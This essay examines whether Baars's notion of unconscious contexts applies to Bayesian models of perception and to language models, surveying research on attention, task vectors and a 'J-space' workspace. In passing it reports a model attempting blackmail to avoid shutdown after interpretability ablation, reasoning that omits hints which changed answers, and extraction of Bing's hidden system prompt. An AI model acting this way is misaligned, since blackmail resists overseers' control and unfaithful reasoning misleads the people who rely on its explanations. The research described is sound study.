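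Whyte and Smith's model doesn't exactly match Baars's distinction between content and context. The level that provides context for the lower levels also makes a content conscious. The model's priors are closer to what Baars means by context, but the mathematics doesn't require them to be unconscious.

### What enters awareness first

If conscious contents are the brain's best hypotheses, expected things should reach awareness more easily. In 2015, Yair Pinto and colleagues gave people a cue that led them to expect either a face or a house, then used continuous flash suppression to hide pictures of faces and houses. Expected pictures became visible sooner. In 2011, Rachel Denison and colleagues showed people a striped patch that rotated in regular steps, then showed each eye a different patch. People tended to first see the patch that continued the rotation.

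Baars's theory makes a less definite prediction. A context should favour contents that fit it, but contents must also be informative to enter the workspace, so unexpected ones might have the advantage.

Denison and colleagues found such a case in 2016. People watched photographs in fixed but arbitrary sequences until they had learned which picture followed which. When the expected picture appeared to one eye and an unexpected one to the other, people tended to see the unexpected one first. This tendency was unrelated to how well they could recall the sequences, which is also fairly good evidence that the expectation worked unconsciously.

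People may favour the expected picture when they can predict it from a cue or a smooth movement, and the surprising one when they have learned an arbitrary order, but no one has established this. Until someone can predict which effect will occur, explaining both does little to support either theory.

### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

In 2012, the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected that Bayesian models are flexible enough to explain almost any result after the fact. A modeller can give a person a prior of 0.9 if she sees the disc as a bump on 90 per cent of looks, or 0.6 if she does so on 60 per cent. The modeller can also adjust the likelihoods or the rule that turns probabilities into reports.

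In the size-weight illusion, people lift two equally heavy boxes and the smaller one feels heavier. People expect larger things to weigh more, and a prior normally pulls an estimate towards what one expects, so the larger box should feel heavier. In 2016, Megan Peters and colleagues proposed a Bayesian model that produces the illusion, in which the brain compares hypotheses about how dense the objects are. The model may be correct, but if a modeller can find suitable priors for an effect and for its opposite, a good fit is weak evidence that the brain has those priors.

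Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in 2012 that Bayesian inference is a framework for building theories, and that experiments can refute the particular models people build with it. Supporters of active inference make similar concessions. Whyte and colleagues say that it is novel because it is general, not because it makes unique predictions, and Rorot calls the principle behind it a tautology. These points answer the charge that the whole approach is bad science because no experiment could refute it. They also mean that the framework's success is not, by itself, evidence that contexts are priors.

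A more useful reply is to measure the prior in one task and then use the same figure in another. Suppose a woman's judgements of discs imply a prior of 0.9 for light from above. She then learns that only two discs in ten are bumps. The probability that a disc with a bright top is a bump should now be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and the modeller cannot adjust the prior to fit her new judgements. The training experiment by Adams and colleagues passed a test of this kind when the effect carried over to a second task. In 2011, Ahna Girshick and colleagues estimated people's priors about the orientation of lines from their judgements, and found that these priors resembled the frequencies of orientations in photographs. Baars has no comparable way to measure the strength of a context, so his theory could benefit from the Bayesians' methods.

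Researchers can also say beforehand which results would count against their theory. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) do this in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, the published plan for an experiment on motion-induced blindness, in which a steady spot vanishes from awareness when a pattern moves around it. In one condition, people will move their eyes to where the spot was. In the other, they will keep their eyes still while the display moves to give them the same visual input. The researchers hold that a change in what people are conscious of requires active inference, so the spot should reappear sooner when people look towards it. They say that no difference, or the opposite result, would be strong evidence against their theory.

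They had begun collecting data but reported no results. A positive result would be less decisive than a negative one, because under the competing theories in the project, too, looking at something can help people become conscious of it. A positive result would also provide little evidence about contexts, since the experiment varies what people do with their eyes and keeps their expectations as constant as possible.

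## What could count as a context in a language model

Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, turned Baars's theory into working software, and he could say which part of the program was a context. It is much harder to identify a context in a language model, because nobody designed the model around Baars's theory.

### Goal contexts by design

Franklin's group wrote a program called IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, to help the US Navy match sailors with new jobs. According to Conscious Robots' *IDA and LIDA* (2006), IDA processed e-mails from sailors, looked for suitable jobs and negotiated with the sailors, taking account of their preferences and the Navy's policies. The group later added several kinds of learning and called the result LIDA.

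Small pieces of code called codelets carry out much of LIDA's processing. Coalitions of codelets compete, and the program broadcasts the winning coalition's information. The Cognitive Computing Research Group's *Mind according to LIDA* describes this broadcast as the only process in the model that is almost global.

Franklin's group also included Baars's goal contexts in the program. In a glossary by the Cognitive Computing Research Group, a goal context is a coalition of procedures that could achieve a goal, and a goal context hierarchy is a connected stream of these, which works as a partial plan. Baars used the term slightly differently, equating a goal context with an intention. The glossary has a separate entry for "goal", with wanting to drink orange juice as the example, and the goal context would be the set of procedures that could get the juice. The glossary also lists feelings such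 as hunger and fear separately, although Baars and Franklin treated motives and emotions as goal contexts.

Franklin could identify contexts in his programs because he had already decided which step was the broadcast. Anything that affected the broadcast without being part of it could then count as unconscious. But calling the broadcast conscious doesn't show that the program experienced anything.

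### How a transformer produces the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers that each update them. These changing vectors, called activations, are the model's hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the vector for the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

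Each layer does two main things. One part of it transforms the vector at each position separately. The other part, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" before it. To do this, the layer computes three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "bank" with the key for each token up to and including "bank". The better the match, the more that token's value contributes to the result. In symbols:

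Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables containing the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ, which is K with its rows and columns swapped, gives a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

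Suppose the text is "muddy river bank", and the scores for "bank" are 0 with "muddy", 2 with "river" and 1 with itself. Softmax raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Two-thirds of what attention adds to "bank" therefore comes from "river". A real model does many such calculations in every layer.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes queries, keys, values and everything else. These weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. They are different from the attention weights in the example, which the model recalculates for each text.

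A token's keys and values don't change when new tokens follow it, because each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The program can therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

### What "unconscious" would mean

Engineers use "context" to mean the text that a model is processing, which is almost the opposite of Baars's usage. The text is more like a person's surroundings, which he didn't count as context.

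A more basic problem is that, by Baars's definition, a context must affect something conscious. If nothing in a language model is conscious, the whole model is unconscious in the same sense as a spam filter, and no part of it is a context.

We could solve this by showing that the model has a global workspace and then accepting Baars's view that the contents of a workspace are conscious. Or we could drop the reference to consciousness and read the definition functionally. A "content" would then be information that the model can report and use in many tasks. A "context" would be an active representation that affects such a content but that the model can't report at the time. This reading can't support Baars's claims about experience, but researchers can test it without first knowing whether any model is conscious.

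The table applies the functional reading to five candidates.

| Candidate | Represents something? | Active? | Affects what the model can report? | Unavailable for report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | yes | yes, through the vectors computed from it | yes | usually not, as the model can often quote it |
| Conversation history | yes | yes, in the same way | yes | usually not |
| Key-value cache | yes | yes, when attention uses it | yes | partly: the model can quote the words but not the vectors |
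| Current hidden state | yes | yes | yes | probably much of it |
| Trained weights | some patterns in them do | used constantly, but much of what they store has no effect on a given word | yes | yes, though the model can state many of the facts they store |

### Text that the model can quote

A system prompt is text placed before a conversation to instruct the model how to behave. It resembles an unconscious context in that it represents things, can be mistaken (for example, by giving the wrong date), and can affect every reply. Although users may not see the prompt, it isn't hidden from the model. In February 2023, Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to print its instructions, including one not to reveal its code name, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

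Even if a model can quote an instruction, the instruction could have affected its earlier replies without being available for report at the time, as a rule about "a" and "an" can affect what a speaker says.

However, the words of the system prompt remain in the text, and attention can draw on them for every new token. In Ach's experiments, people added or subtracted pairs of digits without thinking of the instruction again. The system prompt is more like the word "add" printed above every pair. The prompt and the conversation history are therefore more like text a person can look at any time than like an unconscious frame.

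The knowledge a prompt calls up is a better candidate for a context than the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is only "You are a pharmacist", and the model then interprets "scales" as a weighing instrument rather than part of a fish. The prompt doesn't mention scales, so the model must be combining it with knowledge from training. The title of the washing-clothes passage likewise calls up far more knowledge than it contains. In the model, this knowledge would be somewhere in the hidden state, so we would have to look for the context there instead of in the prompt.

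### A cache with no history of its own

In a standard transformer, the text and the weights completely determine the key-value cache, even though it looks like a memory of what the model has been through. If a program deletes the cache halfway through a conversation, it can run the same text through the model again and get the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences.

A boat trip can change how the horizon looks to a person afterwards. But if one copy of a language model has just processed a thousand pages about sailing and another has not, both will treat the next text in the same way, unless that text includes those pages. Chatbots that appear to remember earlier conversations typically do so because a program saves notes and adds them to the text the model processes.

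The cache could still contain contexts. Baars never says that a context must be impossible to reconstruct from other information. Beyond the first layer, the stored vectors also reflect how the model has processed each word in light of the words before it. For example, the value for "bank" may already contain information from an earlier "river".

The cache also can't be revised. When a model processes "The ship sailed past the harbor sank", it computes the keys and values for "sailed" before it reaches "sank" and doesn't change them afterwards. If they favour the wrong parse, any correction has to happen at a later word. This looks a little like a reader committing to the wrong parse, but the vectors for "sailed" may preserve both parses, and researchers would have to examine them to find out. So the cache is better understood as a place where a context might be stored than as a context itself.

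### Weights and hidden states

The trained weights correspond roughly to a person's long-term knowledge, and as a whole they are too varied to count as one context. They store a great deal about laundry, for example, but most of it has no effect when the text is about chess. Baars would call such knowledge a potential context at most. A general tendency in the weights, such as a preference for treating the first verb as the main verb, is more like the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. It could affect how the model processes almost any sentence, and it can be wrong.

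The hidden state is the most promising candidate because it changes with the text and contains the representations that are affecting the output at that moment. But it also contains whatever the model is about to say, so calling all of it context would be like calling everything in a person's brain context, including her conscious thoughts. To look for contexts in the hidden state, we need a way to separate the part that is available for report from the part that isn't, which a workspace would provide.

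### Building a workspace around the model

In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for a workspace in language agents rather than in the transformer alone. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's observations, beliefs and goals as sentences. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps almost everything in one file, called the memory stream. To choose an action, it retrieves entries that are recent, important and relevant to the situation.

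Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, if global workspace theory is right, a system is conscious when it meets four conditions. They conclude that Park's agents don't meet all of them, but would after a simple change to the program.

| Condition | Park's agents | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Several modules work in parallel | doubtful, because one file serves perception, belief, desire and planning | separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans |
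| Representations compete to get through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the workspace influence which ones win | no, because everything enters the file | a function selects 50 items at a time |
| The workspace maintains and manipulates the representations and makes them more coherent | largely, through reflection and planning | yes |
| The workspace broadcasts the results to enough of the modules | in part, as the file is connected to perception and action | it sends results to two of the three modules |

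The 50 items would include the ten most salient observations. The other 40 places would go to whichever beliefs, desires and plans were most important, relevant and recent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set a lower standard than Patrick Butlin and colleagues, whose influential 2023 checklist of indicators of AI consciousness requires a workspace with limited capacity that broadcasts to every module. The modified agent sends nothing back to its perception module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a conscious person would stay conscious if she gained a module that sent information to her workspace but received none, or if her working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand. They therefore don't think that broadcasting to every module or having a limited capacity is essential.

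These thought experiments are less persuasive than they seem. They begin with someone who is already conscious and make one change, so whatever made her conscious may still be present. They don't show that a system built without full broadcast or a limited workspace would become conscious.

Critics also point out that very simple systems could meet conditions like these. Five artificial neurons might come close, with two for the senses, two for the workspace and one to move a robotic limb. Hardly anyone would call such a system conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that this is a problem for most functional theories, not just theirs. They also suggest that consciousness may require something more, such as thought or agency, which five neurons would lack but a language agent might have.

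A related objection is that global workspace theory may leave out conditions for consciousness that all people meet, such as having a living body, because psychologists developed it to explain why some information in a person is conscious and some isn't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they know of no missing condition that would both fit their approach and exclude language agents. But their approach assumes that consciousness depends on high-level information processing, which rules out a biological condition, so their argument won't persuade anyone who thinks living cells are essential.

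None of their four conditions mentions contexts, though contexts are one of Baars's three basic constructs. Baars complained in 2011 that many discussions of his theory covered only a fifth of it. A system could meet all four conditions without anything that influences the workspace from outside the way a context does.

The modified agent, however, could have contexts, because its belief module can draw inferences while the workspace is doing something else. Suppose the agent is planning a party, and its belief module stores the sentence "My neighbour hates noise". The module might infer that the party should be elsewhere, and that conclusion might enter the workspace without the belief about the neighbour. The belief would then be an active representation that influenced the contents of the workspace from outside it. This would fit Baars's definition fairly well, and the agent could still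 report the belief if it later entered the workspace.

### A workspace inside the model

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that a language model had developed something like a workspace during training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a technique for finding it, called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the technique estimates how much a small change in a layer's hidden state would make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. It averages these estimates over many texts to find the representations that the model is generally ready to put into words, which the researchers call the J-space.

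The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity. Anthropic says the model uses it for complex reasoning but can speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without it. If this is right, we should look for contexts in the rest of the hidden state.

The researchers don't claim to have found every part of Baars's theory in the model. The model has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction for each token, whereas a brain has loops that can keep a content active.

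*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic, who disagree about how much the paper's results show. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, find many close parallels with the human workspace. But they say researchers have yet to fully demonstrate the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the model's workspace, which they regard as a sign of conscious access in the brain. They add that the model's successive layers and repeated production of tokens may partly make up for its lack of loops.

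In the same collection, Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning while others are not. But the available ones might become available in unrelated ways, some for arithmetic and others for creative writing, and then they wouldn't form a single stream, let alone a workspace that coordinates separate modules. A third commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on another model, Qwen, but took no strong position on whether the J-space is like a global workspace.

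The functional reading of "context" requires only the weakest of these claims, that the model can report some of its representations and not others. Baars's theory requires more, because a loose set of reportable representations could include more than one interpretation of something ambiguous.

Dehaene and Naccache also use Baars's term, suggesting that what the J-space contains at any moment may be best understood as a single "context" in his sense. This could cause confusion, because Baars would call that a content. The J-space is supposed to be the part of the model that corresponds to consciousness, so his contexts would have to be outside it.

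However, a representation outside the J-space isn't necessarily a context. The lens can easily miss a concept that has no single token, such as "sheepdog", which the model might represent and be able to report even though the lens finds nothing. Even a representation that the model can't report may not be a context. Language models count the characters in a line to predict where it will end, and this count normally stays outside the J-space. But if the count affects only where the line breaks, it is more like one of Baars's specialised processors. To find a context, researchers would need to change a representation that the model can't report and see whether this changes what appears in the J-space, such as which meaning of "bank" the model is ready to talk about.

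## Experiments on hidden influences in language models

Researchers can read every number in a language model's hidden state, change some of them while the model processes a text, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. This is close to giving a person the same sentence twice with only one of her unconscious assumptions changed, which nobody can do.

### One reading or several

In 2019, researchers at Google plotted the vectors that BERT, an early transformer, computed for the word "die" in different sentences. The vectors formed separate clusters for the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article. A word's vector therefore comes to reflect its meaning in the sentence, but the clusters don't show whether BERT briefly activates the other meanings first, as Swinney found that people do.

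In a 2025 paper, Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller looked for rejected parses of garden-path sentences in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They split the hidden state into many components, some of which respond to recognisable features of grammar, and identified which ones affected how the model would continue the sentence. Most of the active components favoured one parse, but some favoured the other, so the models seemed to give weight to both at once. When the models later answered questions about the sentences, they apparently did not reuse the components that had guided their next-word predictions, though larger models may differ.

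*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers replaced a country name with an artificial blend of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the hidden state was usually close to one country or the other, and a small change in the blend could switch which one. With evenly balanced blends, the country the model settled on varied from sentence to sentence.

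This resembles the way people settle on one meaning of an ambiguous word, except that it happens over a model's layers instead of over fractions of a second. But ordinary text never contains a blend of two countries. An ambiguous word like "bank" enters a model as a single vector, from which the model has to derive both meanings, so researchers would need to repeat the measurements with real ambiguous words.

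### States that set a task or a character

A language model that reads "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" will usually continue with "Lima" without being told the task. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson showed that a single vector can carry much of what a model learns from such examples. They gave models including LLaMA 13B and GPT-J several examples, copied the hidden state at the last arrow, and inserted it while the model processed a new question with no examples. The models kept roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples. When the text contained examples of a different task, the models tended to follow the inserted "task vector" rather than those examples.

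Eric Todd and colleagues traced similar states in GPT-J and other models to a small number of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. In their 2023 experiments, adding the heads' average output from a task of naming opposites could make a model produce a word's opposite in the middle of ordinary prose.

A task vector works much like the instruction in Ach's experiments, since it determines which answer follows without being the answer. It is also a better candidate for a context than a system prompt, because the examples are no longer in the model's text. But these experiments did not show that the model couldn't report the task. Other researchers have read such vectors as words, and the attention heads that carry them lie at about the same depth as those that spread J-space content. If the vector for opposites makes the model ready to say "opposite", it is closer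 to a conscious content than to a context.

Persona vectors represent character traits in much the same way that task vectors represent tasks. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to behave in opposite ways, for example to flatter the user or to be frank, and subtracted the average hidden state for frankness from the one for flattery. Adding the resulting vector made the models more flattering. How strongly the vector was already present at the end of a prompt also helped to predict how flattering the reply would be. This is good evidence that a disposition was active, but again it isn't evidence that the model can't describe that disposition.

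Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. On their account, a model behaves as if it were working out which hidden task produced the examples:

P(answer | examples, question) = Σ P(answer | task, question) × P(task | examples)

The sum covers all the possible tasks. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "name the capital" and 0.3 to "name the largest city". The example "France → Paris" fits both tasks equally well, so the probabilities don't change. The model should then answer "Ankara" for Turkey with probability 0.7 and "Istanbul" with probability 0.3. If the next example is "Australia → Canberra", it rules out "name the largest city", and the probability of "Ankara" rises to 1.

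Xie's team showed that small models trained on artificial text with hidden topics could learn in context as the theory predicts. The theory fits large models less well. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested models including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on simple sequences. If a Bayesian model extends a sequence with its own guesses, its predictions should stay the same on average, because its own guesses add no new information. The models often failed this test, so Bayesian inference is at best an approximate description of what they do. The theory also doesn't cover whether a model can report the task it has inferred.

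### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. They wrote out their reasoning before each answer, but only one of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the pattern.

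Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, did better but still often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

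Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, the models gave reasons that left out an actual influence. But failing to mention something is different from being unable to report it. The professor's remark was in the text, and the model could presumably have quoted it if asked. Training may also have taught models to write explanations that look like good arguments, and citing a professor's opinion is a poor argument. To show that the influence was hidden from the model, an experimenter would have to ask it directly whether the remark had changed its answer, and compare its replies in cases where the remark had and hadn't done so.

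Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but has to write down its working if using the hint takes several steps. When they made the hints harder to use, the models' written reasoning showed the hints being used. Unmentioned hints are therefore good evidence that written reasoning can be incomplete, but weak evidence of anything like an unconscious context.

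### What models can report about themselves

Some influences that never appear in the text do show up in a model's reports. In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described training GPT-4o on examples in which it made risky choices. The examples never used a word like "risk", but the model then described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. Another version, trained to write code with security flaws, gave itself a low score for writing secure code.

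There is a simpler explanation for these models' self-descriptions than that they had noticed their own dispositions. Later in 2025, Atticus Wang and colleagues found that training of this kind on Gemma models often has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the hidden state. A vector that represents risk could make a model both choose gambles and call itself bold, so the description need not depend on the model observing its choices.

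Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out such explanations in October 2025. He planted a concept in a model by adding the concept's vector to the model's hidden state, then asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the most effective strength, and almost never claimed to detect one when he had planted nothing. In the successful cases, the model had not yet written anything about the concept when it said it had noticed something, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words.

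The result shows that models can sometimes access a change in their hidden state, although they missed most of the changes. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* doubts that Anthropic's introspection experiments reveal introspection at all, and argues that other explanations fit the data better once researchers add proper controls. Baars's question doesn't depend on settling this dispute. A planted concept would be an interesting candidate for a context only if it affected what the model says without the model reporting it.

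### How researchers found the J-space

The J-space experiments go further, because they separate what a model is ready to report from everything else in its hidden state. Let *h* be the hidden state at one layer, and let *J* be a table of how much a small change to each number in *h* changes the numbers in the final layer, averaged over a thousand passages. The model already has its own table, *W*, for turning the final layer into scores for words. Leaving out a rescaling step, the Jacobian lens calculates:

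word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

When Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers then replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", and the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swaps like this changed the answer as expected in 70 per cent of 50 similar questions. They worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answers, so the activity for "spider" probably didn't just represent the answer 8.

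If the J-space broadcasts its contents, many processes should be able to use the same item. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Country swaps nearly always worked, while number swaps never did at the normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the method looks for them in the wrong place.

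The most important comparison for Baars's theory is between the part of a concept's representation inside the J-space and the part outside it. The researchers swapped each part separately in two tasks. In the first, the model had to name an item from a category, such as a sport, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among its five most likely answers. In the second, the model answered questions with an unstated middle step, and a swap succeeded if the new answer was its most likely answer.

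| Task | Swapping the part inside | Swapping the part outside | Swapping the part outside while holding the J-space part fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only a small fraction of the representation, but had most of the effect.

Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It could still detect an inserted French sentence. The model evidently had another representation of the language, which guided its writing but not its answers about the language.

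The researchers also adapted Jacoby and Kelley's avoidance test. They described a trip that implied France and asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Deliberately avoiding an answer seems to require the J-space in a way that giving the answer doesn't.

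The J-space is less like Baars's workspace in capacity. When told to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, the model could represent both at the same word. A person would probably find it hard to think of both at once. An idea and a sum interfered with each other more, and rarely appeared together at one word. The fruit and animal result doesn't break Baars's rule that the workspace admits only consistent contents, because fruits and animals don't contradict each other.

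Some J-space contents never appear in the model's answer. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space as it read the story. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the activity for such words. That activity therefore influenced the model's behaviour, whether or not the model wrote that the story was fake. But because the activity was in the J-space, it corresponds to a thought a person keeps to herself, which Baars would call a conscious content.

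### Is the J-space a workspace by definition?

The Intrinsic Perspective objects that the researchers defined the J-space by what the model is disposed to say, so its contents are unsurprisingly reportable. It argues that the other findings are also expected, because information that can affect many possible outputs is bound to be useful to later layers, and the sudden choice between blended countries is just the model settling on an interpretation. A cruder method, which converts a middle layer directly into words, recovers much of the same structure.

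The objection is strong against using the J-space as evidence of consciousness, because if consciousness simply is reportability, no experiment that measures reportability could show that the theory is wrong. The objection is weaker against the functional reading of Baars's definition, which makes no claim about consciousness. Some of the results could also have turned out differently. For example, the definition of the J-space doesn't guarantee that changing "Spanish" to "French" will change the model's choice of author but not its Spanish prose.

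The evidence for wide broadcasting is more open to objection. Butlin's group points out, in the collection of commentaries that includes Dehaene and colleagues, that a method designed to find directions with large effects on later words will tend to find directions that many parts of the model use. They would be more convinced by attention heads that carried the whole J-space accurately and little else. Some evidence suggests that such heads exist. Disabling the one per cent of heads that best fitted this description cut the rate at which the model reported planted concepts from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

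Critics also doubt that the J-space occupies a distinct band of layers. The researchers excluded the last layers because the J-space there mostly matches the next word, and they admit they drew this boundary partly after seeing the data. The three-part division was sharp in Sonnet 4.5 but more gradual in some other models. The Intrinsic Perspective cites an early outside analysis of open models that found no sharp division, though it was not an exact replication. If that finding holds up, a workspace with clear boundaries may be peculiar to one model. That would make it harder to say where a context ends and a content begins, but it wouldn't invalidate the results of the swaps.

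### Testing for a context

The two-step questions in the table of swaps already show activity outside the J-space steering activity inside it. When the researchers held the J-space part fixed, most of the outside part's effect disappeared, so that portion must have passed through the J-space.

This isn't enough to make the outside part a context. In these swaps, a representation of China outside the J-space seems to have brought "China" into it, much as one of Baars's specialised processors sends its result to the workspace. A context should shape a *different* content, as the expectation of a rolling deck changes how the horizon looks.

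Grammatical tense is a better candidate for an unconscious context. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a past-tense sentence strongly activates a representation of tense outside the J-space, while the word "past" ranks low among the words the model is ready to output. The model still continues in the right tense. The tense representation is active, can be wrong and affects the output, but the researchers didn't test whether it affects which other contents enter the J-space.

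An experiment could use the word "saw". In a present-tense story, "they saw the logs" means that they cut the logs, but in a past-tense story it usually means that they noticed them. The experimenter would give the model a present-tense story and, just before "saw", change the representation of tense outside the J-space to "past". She would hold words such as "past" and "present" at their original levels in the J-space, let the rest of the J-space change, and check whether it contained words about cutting or seeing.

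| Result of changing the tense representation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The J-space changes from cutting to seeing | tense is acting as a context |
| It changes only if words for tense can also enter the J-space | tense is acting as a content |
| The model continues in the past tense, but the J-space still contains cutting | tense is acting as a specialised processor |

The experimenter would also have to make a random change of the same size, to check that the effect came from tense and not just from disturbing the model. The change should be no larger than the difference between real present-tense and past-tense stories, because a very large change could put the model in a state that no text would produce.

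She would need to be sure that the model couldn't report the tense representation at that moment. The lens can miss ideas that have no single word, so she should also search with the researchers' newer methods for finding phrases. Asking the model about tense could bring the answer into the J-space, just as asking people about a rule makes them think of it. But she can run the model on the same story twice and ask about tense in only one run. If the J-space shows no sign of tense in the run without the question, a correct answer in the other run doesn't count against calling tense a context, since Baars requires only that a context be unconscious at the time.

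A second experiment could test Baars's claim that people become conscious of part of a context when something strongly violates it. After a long story in the present tense, a sentence in the past tense should bring words such as "past" or "tense" into the J-space, but a mild irregularity should not. If the tense representation passed both tests, it would behave as Baars says a context does. It would meet his full definition only if the contents of the J-space were conscious, which neither experiment could establish.
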